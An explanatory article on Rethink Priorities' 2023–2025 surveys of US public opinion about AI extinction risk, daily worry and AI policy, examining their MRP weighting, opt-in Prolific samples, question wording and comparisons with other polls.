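# Rethink Priorities' surveys of US public opinion on AI risk and policy

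## The 2023 surveys and how they estimate national opinion

In 2023 the US think tank Rethink Priorities ran surveys asking American adults how likely they thought it was that artificial intelligence (AI) would cause human extinction, how much they worried about AI in daily life, and which AI policies they supported. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported the first results. More people supported a pause in some AI development than opposed it, but most said they worried about AI only a little or not at all.

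Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit based in San Francisco that researches animal welfare, global health, climate change and AI for policymakers and philanthropists. Jamie Elsey and David Moss wrote the reports on its two large AI polls of 2023. Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) credits a smaller follow-up study to Moss and Willem Sleegers. The organisation has since started Pulse, a repeated survey of US adults.

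In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. The polling company YouGov asked about the pause in two polls that April, and its results also suggested that many Americans took the idea of extinction from AI seriously. Elsey and Moss thought some of those figures "perhaps surprisingly high" and wanted to know whether they depended on YouGov's wording.

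Rethink Priorities' April survey was a conceptual replication of YouGov's, meaning it tested an earlier finding with changed questions or methods. Agreement between the two is informative because it means the finding held up under different wording. A gap between their figures is harder to interpret because Rethink Priorities changed the wording, some of the answer options and the pool of respondents all at once, and any of these could explain it.

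### The three studies

The June survey came within days of a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elsey and Moss reported the results in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), under the forum names Jamie E and David_Moss. About a quarter of the public disagreed with the statement. For a follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new group of people to explain their answers.

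| Study | Date (2023) | Recruited | Analysed | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April survey | 14 April | 2,523 | 2,444 | Pause, regulation, worry, extinction |
| June survey | 2–3 June | 2,503 | 2,407 | CAIS statement, worry, extinction |
| Follow-up study | August (report) | 1,101 | 342 | Reasons for disagreeing with the CAIS statement |

The PDF report gives the first date as 14 April throughout, but the copy that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 14 April in the summary and 21 April in the methodology. Both versions have the same sample sizes and headline estimates.

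The follow-up study's 342 analysed respondents are the people who disagreed with the statement, and Rethink Priorities did not weight them to match the population, so the study's percentages describe only those respondents. The national estimates discussed below come from the April and June surveys, which used the same method.

### From a Prolific sample to a national figure

All the respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for money. They were an opt-in sample because they chose to join a panel, whereas pollsters pick the people in a probability sample at random from the population. Rethink Priorities accepted any registered adult living in the US and set no quotas to keep the shares of groups such as graduates or Democrats near their national levels. People browsing Prolific saw only the title "A survey about current attitudes", which made it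 harder for those with a special interest in AI to seek out the survey. The April survey paid £0.75 for about five minutes and the June survey £0.60 for about four.

Respondents also had to pass two attention checks placed among ordinary demographic questions, one at the start of the survey and one towards the end. Rethink Priorities excluded 79 people in April and 96 in June because they failed a check, refused consent or did not finish the questionnaire.

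Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate national opinion from the remaining Prolific users' answers. Pollsters often use MRP to estimate opinion or votes from samples that do not resemble the population.

The first step is a regression, which estimates from the sample how answers vary with age, sex, race, education, household income, party, region, state and the Republican share of each state's 2020 vote. It also allows the effect of race to differ between men and women, and the effect of education to differ by age. The regression is "multilevel", meaning that it treats groups as related to each other. If only a handful of respondents live in Wyoming, for example, the model pulls the estimate for Wyoming towards results from elsewhere.

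Poststratification then weights the prediction for each combination of characteristics, called a "cell", by the number of adults who have it. These counts came from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. The Census Bureau does not ask about party, so Elsey and Moss fitted a second multilevel model to the 2020 Cooperative Election Study and used it to estimate how each cell divides between the parties.

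Just four categories each for age, education, income and race, along with two sexes and 51 states (counting the District of Columbia), would give 26,112 cells before party is included, or more than ten for every respondent. Most cells contain nobody from the sample, so the method needs a model to predict answers for the kinds of people the survey never reached.

The national estimate is the average of the predictions, weighted by the size of the cells:

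**national estimate = Σ (Nⱼ × pⱼ) ÷ Σ Nⱼ**

Here Nⱼ is the number of adults in cell j, pⱼ is the predicted answer for that cell (for example, the proportion who support a pause), and Σ is the sum over all cells.

An invented example shows the correction at work. Suppose a survey asks about some policy and there are only four cells:

| Cell (invented figures) | Share of population | Share of sample | Predicted support |
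|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| Under 50, no degree | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| 50 or over, degree | 15% | 20% | 55% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 35% | 10% | 65% |

Young graduates are overrepresented in the sample, and they support the policy least. Weighting each group's support by its share of the sample gives 48% support overall. Weighting by population share instead gives (0.20 × 40) + (0.30 × 50) + (0.15 × 55) + (0.35 × 65) = 54%, which changes the estimate from minority to majority support.

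The same method produces the margins of error. The model is Bayesian, so it produces many plausible predictions for each cell instead of one, and the formula turns these into a range of national estimates. Elsey and Moss report the mean of these estimates and their 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that contains 95% of them. In June, for example, they estimated that 13% of adults would put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, with an interval of 11.1% to 14.6%. The intervals reflect the limited number of respondents and the uncertainty in the model, but not any error that arises because people who join Prolific may differ from other adults.

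### How far the samples represent the country

The press release describes both polls as "post-stratified to be representative of the U.S. population". This is more accurate than "nationally representative" because it describes an adjustment made after the responses were collected. MRP corrects for the variables in the model. For everything else, it relies on the assumption that, within a cell, people who take surveys on Prolific answer like people who don't.

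Suppose this condition fails in the invented example because older people without degrees who use Prolific are unusually comfortable with technology. The sample puts support in their cell at 65%, but true support is 75%. True national support is then 57.5%, but MRP still estimates 54%, and its interval doesn't account for the error.

Elsey and Moss tested one obvious possible source of bias, internet use. They had asked respondents how often they went online, but could not include this variable in MRP, so they adjusted for it with ordinary survey weights. The weighted estimates differed little, if at all, from the MRP figures. Where answers varied with internet use, infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI, so a sample of heavy users should not exaggerate concern.

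About 7% of US adults never use the internet, according to the 2021 figures that Elsey and Moss cite, and no online poll can reach them. But even if their answers to a question differed from everyone else's by 30 percentage points, including them would move the national figure by only about two points. Infrequent internet users are a bigger source of doubt. Those who answer surveys on Prolific are probably unusual among infrequent users, and giving their answers more weight does not correct for that.

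In a discussion of YouGov's first poll, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had suggested the opposite bias. The commenter argued that opt-in panels miss people who are offline or unused to the internet, and that people comfortable online may worry more about AI because they understand the issue better. The commenter cited British research on problem gambling, where YouGov's estimate was far higher than those from probability samples, but conceded that the bias could run the other way for AI. The argument applies equally to Prolific, but the only relevant data in the 2023 surveys, the answers by internet use, go against the direction the commenter guessed.

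A more direct test also suggests that Prolific samples may misestimate some public attitudes to AI. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*) gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 recruited by the research company Ipsos to match the census. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and much more familiar with AI: 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos group. They also saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos group.

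Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not account for the gap in perceived threat between the Prolific users and the Ipsos group. Pauketat and colleagues calculated that those differences should have left the Prolific users seeing slightly more threat. This is the most important result for MRP, because poststratification corrects only the mix of people and so would probably not have closed the gap.

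The evidence leans towards the April and June 2023 surveys having understated concern, by an unknown amount, but it doesn't prove that they did. The Ipsos respondents came from commercial panels too, so their answers aren't a definitive benchmark. They may also have included more people who agree with any statement they are given, since 17% said that sentient AIs already exist, compared with 11% on Prolific.

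Opt-in polls in general do not have a strong record of accuracy. Pew Research Center (2023) compared survey estimates with government figures on 28 variables, such as voting and health, and found that the average error of opt-in samples was twice that of panels recruited by probability sampling. Langer Research Associates (2026) summarized the literature and concluded that statistical adjustment does not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate. However, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy either, though they work for a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample.

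No official figure exists for how many Americans worry about AI, so the usual way to check a survey's estimate is to compare it with other pollsters' results. Comparison with YouGov is a weaker check than it seems, because YouGov also recruits its panel through advertising and partner websites. If people who join survey panels feel differently about AI from other Americans, Rethink Priorities and YouGov could produce similar estimates that are both wrong.

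### Careless, false and AI-written answers

Some people on opt-in panels click through surveys for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined 11,114 opt-in respondents for Pew and found that 18% made at least one almost certainly false claim, such as having visited the International Space Station. Many ordinary attention checks miss these people. Rethink Priorities relied on two such checks plus Prolific's own vetting, and it is hard to say how many insincere answers remained in the data.

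Random answering distorts the percentages for rare answers proportionally more than those for common ones. If 5% of respondents tick one of five boxes at random, an answer that 3% of sincere people would give shows up as nearly 4%, while one that 60% would give drops to 58%. The majorities in the 2023 surveys are therefore fairly safe from this distortion, but the single-digit percentages are less reliable.

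AI itself has since become a source of false answers. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested for AI agents, programs that can fill in a whole questionnaire on their own. At least one test was failed by 6% of 200 respondents on Prolific, 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 2.4% of people the researchers watched take the survey in person. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. A study funded by Prolific flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. A critic quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

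Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, stress in *Reply to Westwood* that people who take a survey themselves but have a chatbot write their answers are a separate problem. This problem may be the more common one. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, and many of the answers looked machine-written.

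Little of this can have affected the April and June estimates, which rest on multiple-choice and numerical answers collected before browser-controlling agents were widely available. The follow-up study is more vulnerable because respondents wrote out their reasons when ChatGPT was already popular. One of the quoted replies, a smooth list of AI's benefits that ends with a call for attention to "ethical issues", reads like a chatbot's work, though this cannot be confirmed.

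### Funding and possible bias

Rethink Priorities paid for the surveys itself. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of that year's polls, warned in a footnote that Rethink Priorities and two other pollsters "may have agendas too". The footnote does not elaborate, but the reports give some grounds for the warning, because the researchers take AI risk seriously and would like others to. Elsey and Moss say their findings may inform "advocacy efforts regarding AI risk mitigation", and the follow-up study discusses how to make warnings about AI more persuasive.

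The June survey contained three more questions about AI, which Jamie E and David_Moss describe as "currently withheld for private analyses". Without them, outside readers cannot tell whether the published answers fairly represent the whole questionnaire.

However, readers know about the missing questions only because the report mentions them in its disclosures, which follow the proposals of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, and also cover funding, recruitment, payment, weighting and limitations. The published results are also not what an advocate would have wanted. Support for a pause was lower than in YouGov's polls, AI ranked last among five named threats to human survival, and more people expected good than harm from AI. Elsey and Moss added that there might be "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions on AI risk.

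The press release is less carefully written than the reports. Its headline leads with support for regulation, and it contains at least one mistake. It reports that 7.9% of those who disagreed with the CAIS statement thought AI was not yet a threat, but the study's figure is 21.6%. The 7.9% is the share who gave that reason and also said other problems mattered more. The mistake is probably a slip, but it makes a common objection look rare. The reports, which print the questions alongside the results, are safer to cite.

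## Belief that AI could cause human extinction

### YouGov's concern question

In early April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), 40% were not very or not at all concerned, and 13% were unsure.

The respondents had just answered two other questions about AI. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other, about a pause in AI development, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". These questions could have made people anxious, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question after the ones on extinction. The new poll first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other threats.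 Respondents could also answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and the 10% who did so skipped the concern question. The total who were concerned was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

This is good evidence that the earlier questions did not create the concern. We learn less from the screening, because people who think extinction from AI is impossible would mostly have answered "not concerned" in the first poll anyway.

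Neither poll shows what the 46% meant by their answer. Elsey and Moss point out that "concerned" could express how probable people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mixture. Someone who puts the chance at 30% but rarely thinks about it could answer "very concerned", and so could someone who puts it at one in a thousand but regards extinction as the worst thing that could ever happen. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had made a similar objection to the first poll, predicting that the wording would slightly inflate concern because some people would use "very concerned" to signal that extinction would be very bad.

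The second poll offers some support for the objection, because YouGov also asked how likely each threat was to end humanity:

| Possible cause | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The two columns are often close, but they differ widely for an act of God. Many people who think God may end the world are apparently not concerned about it. AI ranks fifth of the nine threats by concern but seventh by likelihood.

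Naming a threat also seems to raise concern. Before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and just 43% were at least somewhat concerned, fewer than for AI and far fewer than for nuclear weapons. Yet anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity should presumably be concerned about humanity ending. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The three-point difference for AI is within the margin of error, but the differences for nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change are larger. Any poll that names AI as a possible cause of extinction may raise concern in the same way.

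Some readers have taken the 46% more literally. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, a post from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, relabelled the two answers as "concerned" and "very concerned". This small change hides the fact that most of the 46% chose the milder option, "somewhat concerned".

### How likely people think extinction is

YouGov's likelihood question avoids the ambiguity of "concerned". For AI, 17% of respondents answered "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". YouGov set no time limit, so a respondent could have been thinking of the next decade or the next thousand years.

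Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI was at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer for both periods.

The time limit affects the answers, since the estimate more than doubled between 10 and 50 years with the sample and the answer scale unchanged. YouGov found the same pattern for extinction from any cause, which 18% thought at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium.

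The answer scales also differed. Someone who sees extinction from AI as a real but small possibility might have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll and "slightly likely" in Rethink Priorities', but only "somewhat likely" counts towards the headline figure. YouGov's respondents had also just been thinking about the end of humanity and were rating AI alongside eight other threats.

The samples also differed, and it is hard to say even whether this raised or lowered the results. YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Participants recruited through Prolific tend to know AI well, so more of them might be expected to believe in the threat, but in Pauketat and colleagues' comparison they saw less risk in AI.

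The published data are not enough to work out how much each difference contributed to the gap between 44% and 22%, or between 44% and 9%. Neither of the 2023 reports includes a test in which a random half of the Prolific sample answered YouGov's exact question. Such a test would have helped, because any remaining gap could not have come from the wording.

Both pollsters found that only a minority of people consider extinction from AI likely, though YouGov found a large one. Both also found a difference by age. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those 65 and over, and Elsey and Moss found that older people were less inclined to think extinction from AI at all likely.

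### The chance of extinction by 2100

In June 2023 Jamie E and David_Moss of Rethink Priorities asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, instead of using the earlier verbal scale. They estimated that the most common answer among US adults would be about 1%, the median 15% and the mean 26%, and that 13% would answer exactly zero.

These figures look inconsistent, but one set of answers can easily produce all of them. Suppose ten people give the following (invented) percentages:

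**0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 90**

The most common answer is 1%. The median is 15%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The ten answers add up to 263, so the mean is about 26%. The three highest answers make up 200 of those 263 points, or about three-quarters. If the person who answered 90% had answered 40% instead, the mean would fall to about 21% and the median would not change.

The mean estimate, a 26% chance of extinction from AI, therefore doesn't represent the typical answer. Jamie E and David_Moss warned that the mean "may give a somewhat misleading impression" and recommended showing the whole distribution.

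How the public compares with experts also depends on the statistic used. Jamie E and David_Moss cited estimates ranging from 2% by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. They put the median in a survey of AI researchers at around 5–10%. The public's most common answer is below the researchers' median, but its median and mean are above it.

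Some respondents, though, probably didn't estimate probabilities the way a forecaster would. Jamie E and David_Moss caution that respondents may not fully grasp what the numbers imply, and expect the answers to depend heavily on the question's wording and the answer options. A person who answers 50% may mean "I have no idea" rather than "as likely as not".

Comparing the April and June surveys gives another reason for caution. Jamie E and David_Moss report that 66% of adults chose "not at all likely" in April, but they don't specify which of the two time limits this figure refers to. In June, only 13% chose zero. The June question covered a longer period, which would explain some of the difference. But many people who call an event "not at all likely" would probably still give it a small percentage when asked for a number, and some may give it a larger one.

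Elsey and Moss raised the possibility that some respondents may have given pseudo-opinions, meaning answers made up on the spot about something they had no settled view on. YouGov's results suggest that people can agree quite readily when asked about such threats. A quarter rated an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats.

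Jamie E and David_Moss suggested asking for the probability of several threats, which would show whether people single AI out. If respondents also gave asteroids a median of 15%, we would learn little from the figure for AI about their views on AI in particular.

### Are people hiding their views?

People may also be reluctant to admit their views. They might worry about sounding unhinged if they expect extinction from AI, or naive if they don't. But they may describe others' opinions honestly even when they are embarrassed by their own, so in April Elsey and Moss looked for this bias by asking respondents what share of the US population believed that extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely.

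Respondents guessed what share of the population held the belief by choosing a range, such as 0–10% or 10–20%. An estimated 64% of adults would choose one of those two ranges. The most popular was 0–10%, which is consistent with the 9% who held the belief according to the direct question. Elsey and Moss then fitted a beta distribution, a smooth curve running from 0% to 100%, to turn the ranges into more precise estimates. The mean guess was 18% and the median was 13%.

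These figures could mean that slightly more people expect extinction than say so. But Elsey and Moss note that people may instead overestimate how many others hold the belief, or may struggle with an unfamiliar kind of question, and that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Careless guessing alone would also push the average up, because if the true share is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high. The median is less sensitive to wild guesses, and it is only four points above the direct estimate.

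The check makes it hard to argue that a large hidden majority expects extinction within a decade. Elsey and Moss asked only about the next 10 years, so the check doesn't show what people expect over longer periods.

### AI compared with other threats

A person can think that extinction from AI is possible and still think other threats are more likely. Pollsters have compared the threats in several ways, and AI's share depends a good deal on the method:

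| Format | Country and year | AI | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one cause from a list | US, 2023 | 4% | Nuclear war, 42% |
| Choose up to three from a list | Britain, 2023 | about 17% | Nuclear war, 55% |
| Name three without a list | Britain, 2024 | 9% | Climate change, 58% |

The 4% is the share of respondents in Rethink Priorities' April survey who put AI first among possible causes of human extinction. AI finished behind nuclear war, climate change (27%), asteroid impact (9%) and pandemics (8%). The 4% is easy to misread as a probability. A commenter on the forum version compared it with the 46% for AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, which was an estimate of how likely AI was to be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred.

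Asking respondents to choose a single cause also leaves their second choices unrecorded. Rethink Priorities acknowledged in reply that AI could come last in such a question even if many people considered it the second most likely cause. A respondent who gives nuclear war a 30% chance and AI 25% is counted only under nuclear war. Political differences over other threats can also affect AI's share. An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI, a difference Elsey and Moss attributed partly to fewer Republicans choosing climate change.

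YouGov's British polling let people choose up to three causes of human extinction from a list. About 17% chose AI or robots, and the same share chose bees dying out. The disadvantage of a list is that it can suggest threats people had never thought of.

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down, without a list to choose from, three things they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. After weighting the answers, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 37% for pandemics, 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids and 10% for natural disasters. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, had earlier asked Americans a similar open question, and about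 7% mentioned AI.

The fall from 17% to 9% is probably not due to people giving fewer answers. Most respondents in the 2024 survey named three threats, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average, so a listed threat had less chance of being picked. Climate change, for example, rose from 38% with a list to 58% without one, while AI fell. Rethink Priorities tentatively suggests that AI may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. The surveys also used different panels and took place about a year apart, so the drop is suggestive at best.

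Answers to an open-ended question therefore leave out threats that people would take seriously if reminded of them. The answers also don't show how likely people think each threat is. Someone who puts AI third on the list might think it has a 20% or a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction.

Belief in the threat doesn't make AI a political priority either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. Of those voters, 27% thought humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The "don't care" in the title goes too far, because a voter may care about AI but care more about other issues, such as the cost of living. Asking for only two issues misses these lower-ranked concerns, just as asking for only one cause of extinction misses other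 causes people believe in.

### Polls from September 2026

Two national polls in September 2026 produced much higher figures than those from 2023. Both took place while AI risk was prominent in the news, after warnings about rogue AI agents and a call from Anthropic's chief executive for AI companies to slow down together.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of US adults were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", in the press release's wording. This wording has the same ambiguity as YouGov's question, since "concerned" can refer to probability, severity or anxiety. It also sets a lower bar, because YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. The threat also need not come from AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked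 which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

The rise from 46% to 73% therefore does not measure how much opinion changed. A January 2023 Monmouth University poll of 805 adults is a closer match. It found that 55% were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could "eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The pollster and the wording still differ.

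For Politico's poll, the research company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September about the size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, with 17% choosing "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

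This is closer to a likelihood question than Quinnipiac's, but news reports of the poll give no time limit, and "risk" can refer to how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. A person may also be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, meaning that it's possible, without thinking that it probably will. The 17% may therefore include some people who would have given a low number in Rethink Priorities' June survey.

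Some coverage described these answers as emotions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) both based their headlines on the Politico poll, but a person can see a moderate risk without feeling terror or even fear.

The best evidence of change since 2023 comes from YouGov's tracking of concern about AI ending humanity. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The question is still ambiguous, but this matters less for a trend than for a single figure. Unless liberals now understand "concerned" differently, more of them now see extinction from AI as likely, dreadful or frightening, though the question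 doesn't distinguish between these.

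## Worry about AI in daily life

YouGov's question about being "concerned" mixed how likely people thought harm was with how worried they felt, so Elsey and Moss asked about the two separately in April 2023. To measure worry, they asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on their own lives and on society more broadly. Respondents could answer "not at all", "only a little bit", "a fair amount", "a lot" or "nearly all the time".

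Elsey and Moss estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. In June, Jamie E and David_Moss estimated that 68% worried at most a little. On this evidence, a large share of the public can be concerned about AI ending humanity without what Elsey and Moss call "broad, active emotional engagement" with the issue.

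The question covers every kind of harm. Someone who answers "a lot" may fear losing a job and never have thought about extinction, so the answers don't measure worry about extinction in particular.

Elsey and Moss also acknowledge that they had no comparable figures for worry about other issues, so it's hard to say whether 28% worrying at least a fair amount is low. People might worry just as little, day to day, about nuclear war or climate change.

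### The trend from 2023 to 2025

Rethink Priorities has since repeated the question in Pulse, a survey mainly about charitable giving. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024) reported the answers of 4,890 adults surveyed between July and September 2024. The second wave surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, and Jamie E and David_Moss (2025) reported its results on AI in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*.

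| Answer | April 2023 | June 2023 | July–Sept 2024 | Feb–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | about 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot or nearly all the time | about 8% | about 8% | 14% | about 15% |

In 2025, 56% of adults worried little or not at all, down from 72%. The figures marked "about" come from subtracting the published percentages, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

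To compare whole sets of answers, Rethink Priorities uses the probability of superiority. This is the chance that a random person from one group gives a higher answer than a random person from another, with ties counted as half:

**probability of superiority = (pairs where A is higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs**

A probability of superiority of 0.5 means that neither group tends to give higher answers. Suppose three people in an earlier survey answer "not at all", "only a little bit" and "a fair amount", and three in a later survey answer "only a little bit", "only a little bit" and "a fair amount". Of the nine possible pairs of a later and an earlier respondent, the later one worries more in four, equally in three and less in two. Counting each tie as half, the probability of superiority is (4 + 1.5) ÷ 9, or about 0.61.

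| Comparison | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|
| June 2023 against April 2023 | 0.52 |
| 2024 against April 2023 | 0.58 |
| 2024 against June 2023 | 0.56 |
| 2025 against April 2023 | 0.59 |
| 2025 against June 2023 | 0.57 |
| 2025 against 2024 | 0.51 |

The measure compares two random people, one from each survey, and includes half of the ties. In the 2025 report, Jamie E and David_Moss incorrectly explain 0.57 and 0.59 as meaning that 57–59% of adults would report more worry than they would have in 2023. The published percentages for April 2023 and for 2024 imply that if we pair people at random from the two surveys, the one from 2024 worries more in only about 43% of pairs, equally in 29% and less in 28%. Adding half of the ties to the 43% gives the reported 0.58.

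Jamie E and David_Moss call the rise since 2023 modest but reliable. However, the largest increase came between June 2023 and summer 2024, when Rethink Priorities also changed its source of respondents. The 2023 surveys recruited through Prolific without quotas. According to *Pulse*, Rethink Priorities' full report on the first wave, the 2024 respondents came from panels run by CloudResearch, with quotas for age, income, party and other characteristics. Since Prolific users may see less risk in AI than people on other panels, the change could explain much of the increase even if nobody changed their mind. Some real increase is plausible after a year of news about ChatGPT and its rivals, but the surveys can't separate it from the effect of changing panels.

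The interval around the last value in the table runs from 0.50 to 0.52, so worry may not have risen between the two waves of Pulse. Jamie E and David_Moss thought it might be levelling off as people got used to AI, and planned to check in a third wave later in 2025. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published one, so the series stops well before the alarming polls of September 2026. In a comment on the 2024 results, Moss explained that the team had wanted to run Pulse every month to track reactions to events such as new AI models, but had to switch to every quarter because its funding changed.

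Pulse also allows a limited comparison with other issues, because respondents rated ten charitable causes. AI risk came in the bottom half for importance in 2024. Jacomassi reports in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* that in 2025 it tied with nuclear weapons for the least support for donations. Both scored 1.1 on a scale from -3 to +3, compared with 2.4 for cancer research. Yet nuclear weapons ranked fourth for importance, so weak support for donations doesn't mean people think a problem is minor. Neither rating measures worry, since someone can think cancer research is extremely important without worrying about cancer from day to day.

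### Who worries, and what goes with it

Elsey and Moss found little difference in worry between demographic groups in April 2023. By 2025, women, Democrats and people with lower incomes were more likely than others to worry at least a fair amount.

The 2025 report by Jamie E and David_Moss is inconsistent about how worry differed by race. In the summary, they list white adults among the more worried groups, but in the text accompanying the breakdown, they write that non-white adults worried more. The second statement is probably right, because in the same passage they call it "somewhat surprising" that Asian Americans worried more than white adults.

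In April 2023 Elsey and Moss also examined which beliefs were associated with worry, using a regression that controlled for respondents' other beliefs and demographics. Worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good, followed by expecting extinction within 50 years and then expecting AI to become more intelligent than people.

Elsey and Moss suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction, even for people who believe that extinction may happen. People may also dwell more on problems they can do something about, for example by planning how they would adapt to losing their job. A less interesting possibility that Elsey and Moss also raise is that "more harm than good" covers every kind of bad outcome.

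The result fits the idea that everyday harms drive daily worry, but it's weak evidence for it. The catch-all explanation is hard to dismiss, because the worry question is about negative effects in general, so answers to it would naturally correlate with answers to another question about harm in general. The regression may also understate the role of extinction. Many people who expect AI to wipe out humanity presumably expect more harm than good for that reason, and controlling for their answer about harm removes this part of the link between expecting extinction and worrying.

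### More good or more harm?

The April survey's largest disagreement with earlier polling was also on the good-or-harm question. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. Monmouth University Poll (2023) interviewed 805 randomly selected adults by telephone that January, and 9% expected more good than harm. Marken and Nicola, in *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*, give similar figures from a Gallup web survey of 5,458 adults in May 2023.

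| Survey (2023) | More good | Equal | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | 9% | 46% | 41% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 48% | 19% | 31% |
| Gallup, May | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Elsey and Moss note that Monmouth's poll was older and smaller than theirs. Both points look unimportant given the Gallup results, because Gallup surveyed more people than Rethink Priorities did, and a month later.

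The answer options matter more, because Monmouth and Gallup reported three categories while Rethink Priorities let people choose between several degrees of good and harm. Someone who leans slightly towards "more good" might choose "equal" when there are only three options, so finer options should shrink the middle group.

They can't explain the whole gap. The middle group was 27 points smaller in Rethink Priorities' survey than in Monmouth's. Even if all 27 points had moved to "more good", that answer would have reached only 36%, not the 48% Rethink Priorities found. Finer options should also have increased the share expecting more harm, as people who leaned that way left the middle, but this share was ten points lower. Monmouth's margin of error of 5.7 points could account for some of that, but Gallup's much larger sample gave nearly the same result as Monmouth's.

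Monmouth's description of AI is another likely cause. Just before asking about good and harm, its interviewers said that people sometimes refer to AI as computers "being able to think for themselves". They then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" computers with AI. Elsey and Moss suspect that such language makes people think of a hostile machine with its own aims. It also makes AI sound like a future invention, whereas someone answering in April 2023 without that introduction might have thought of ChatGPT.

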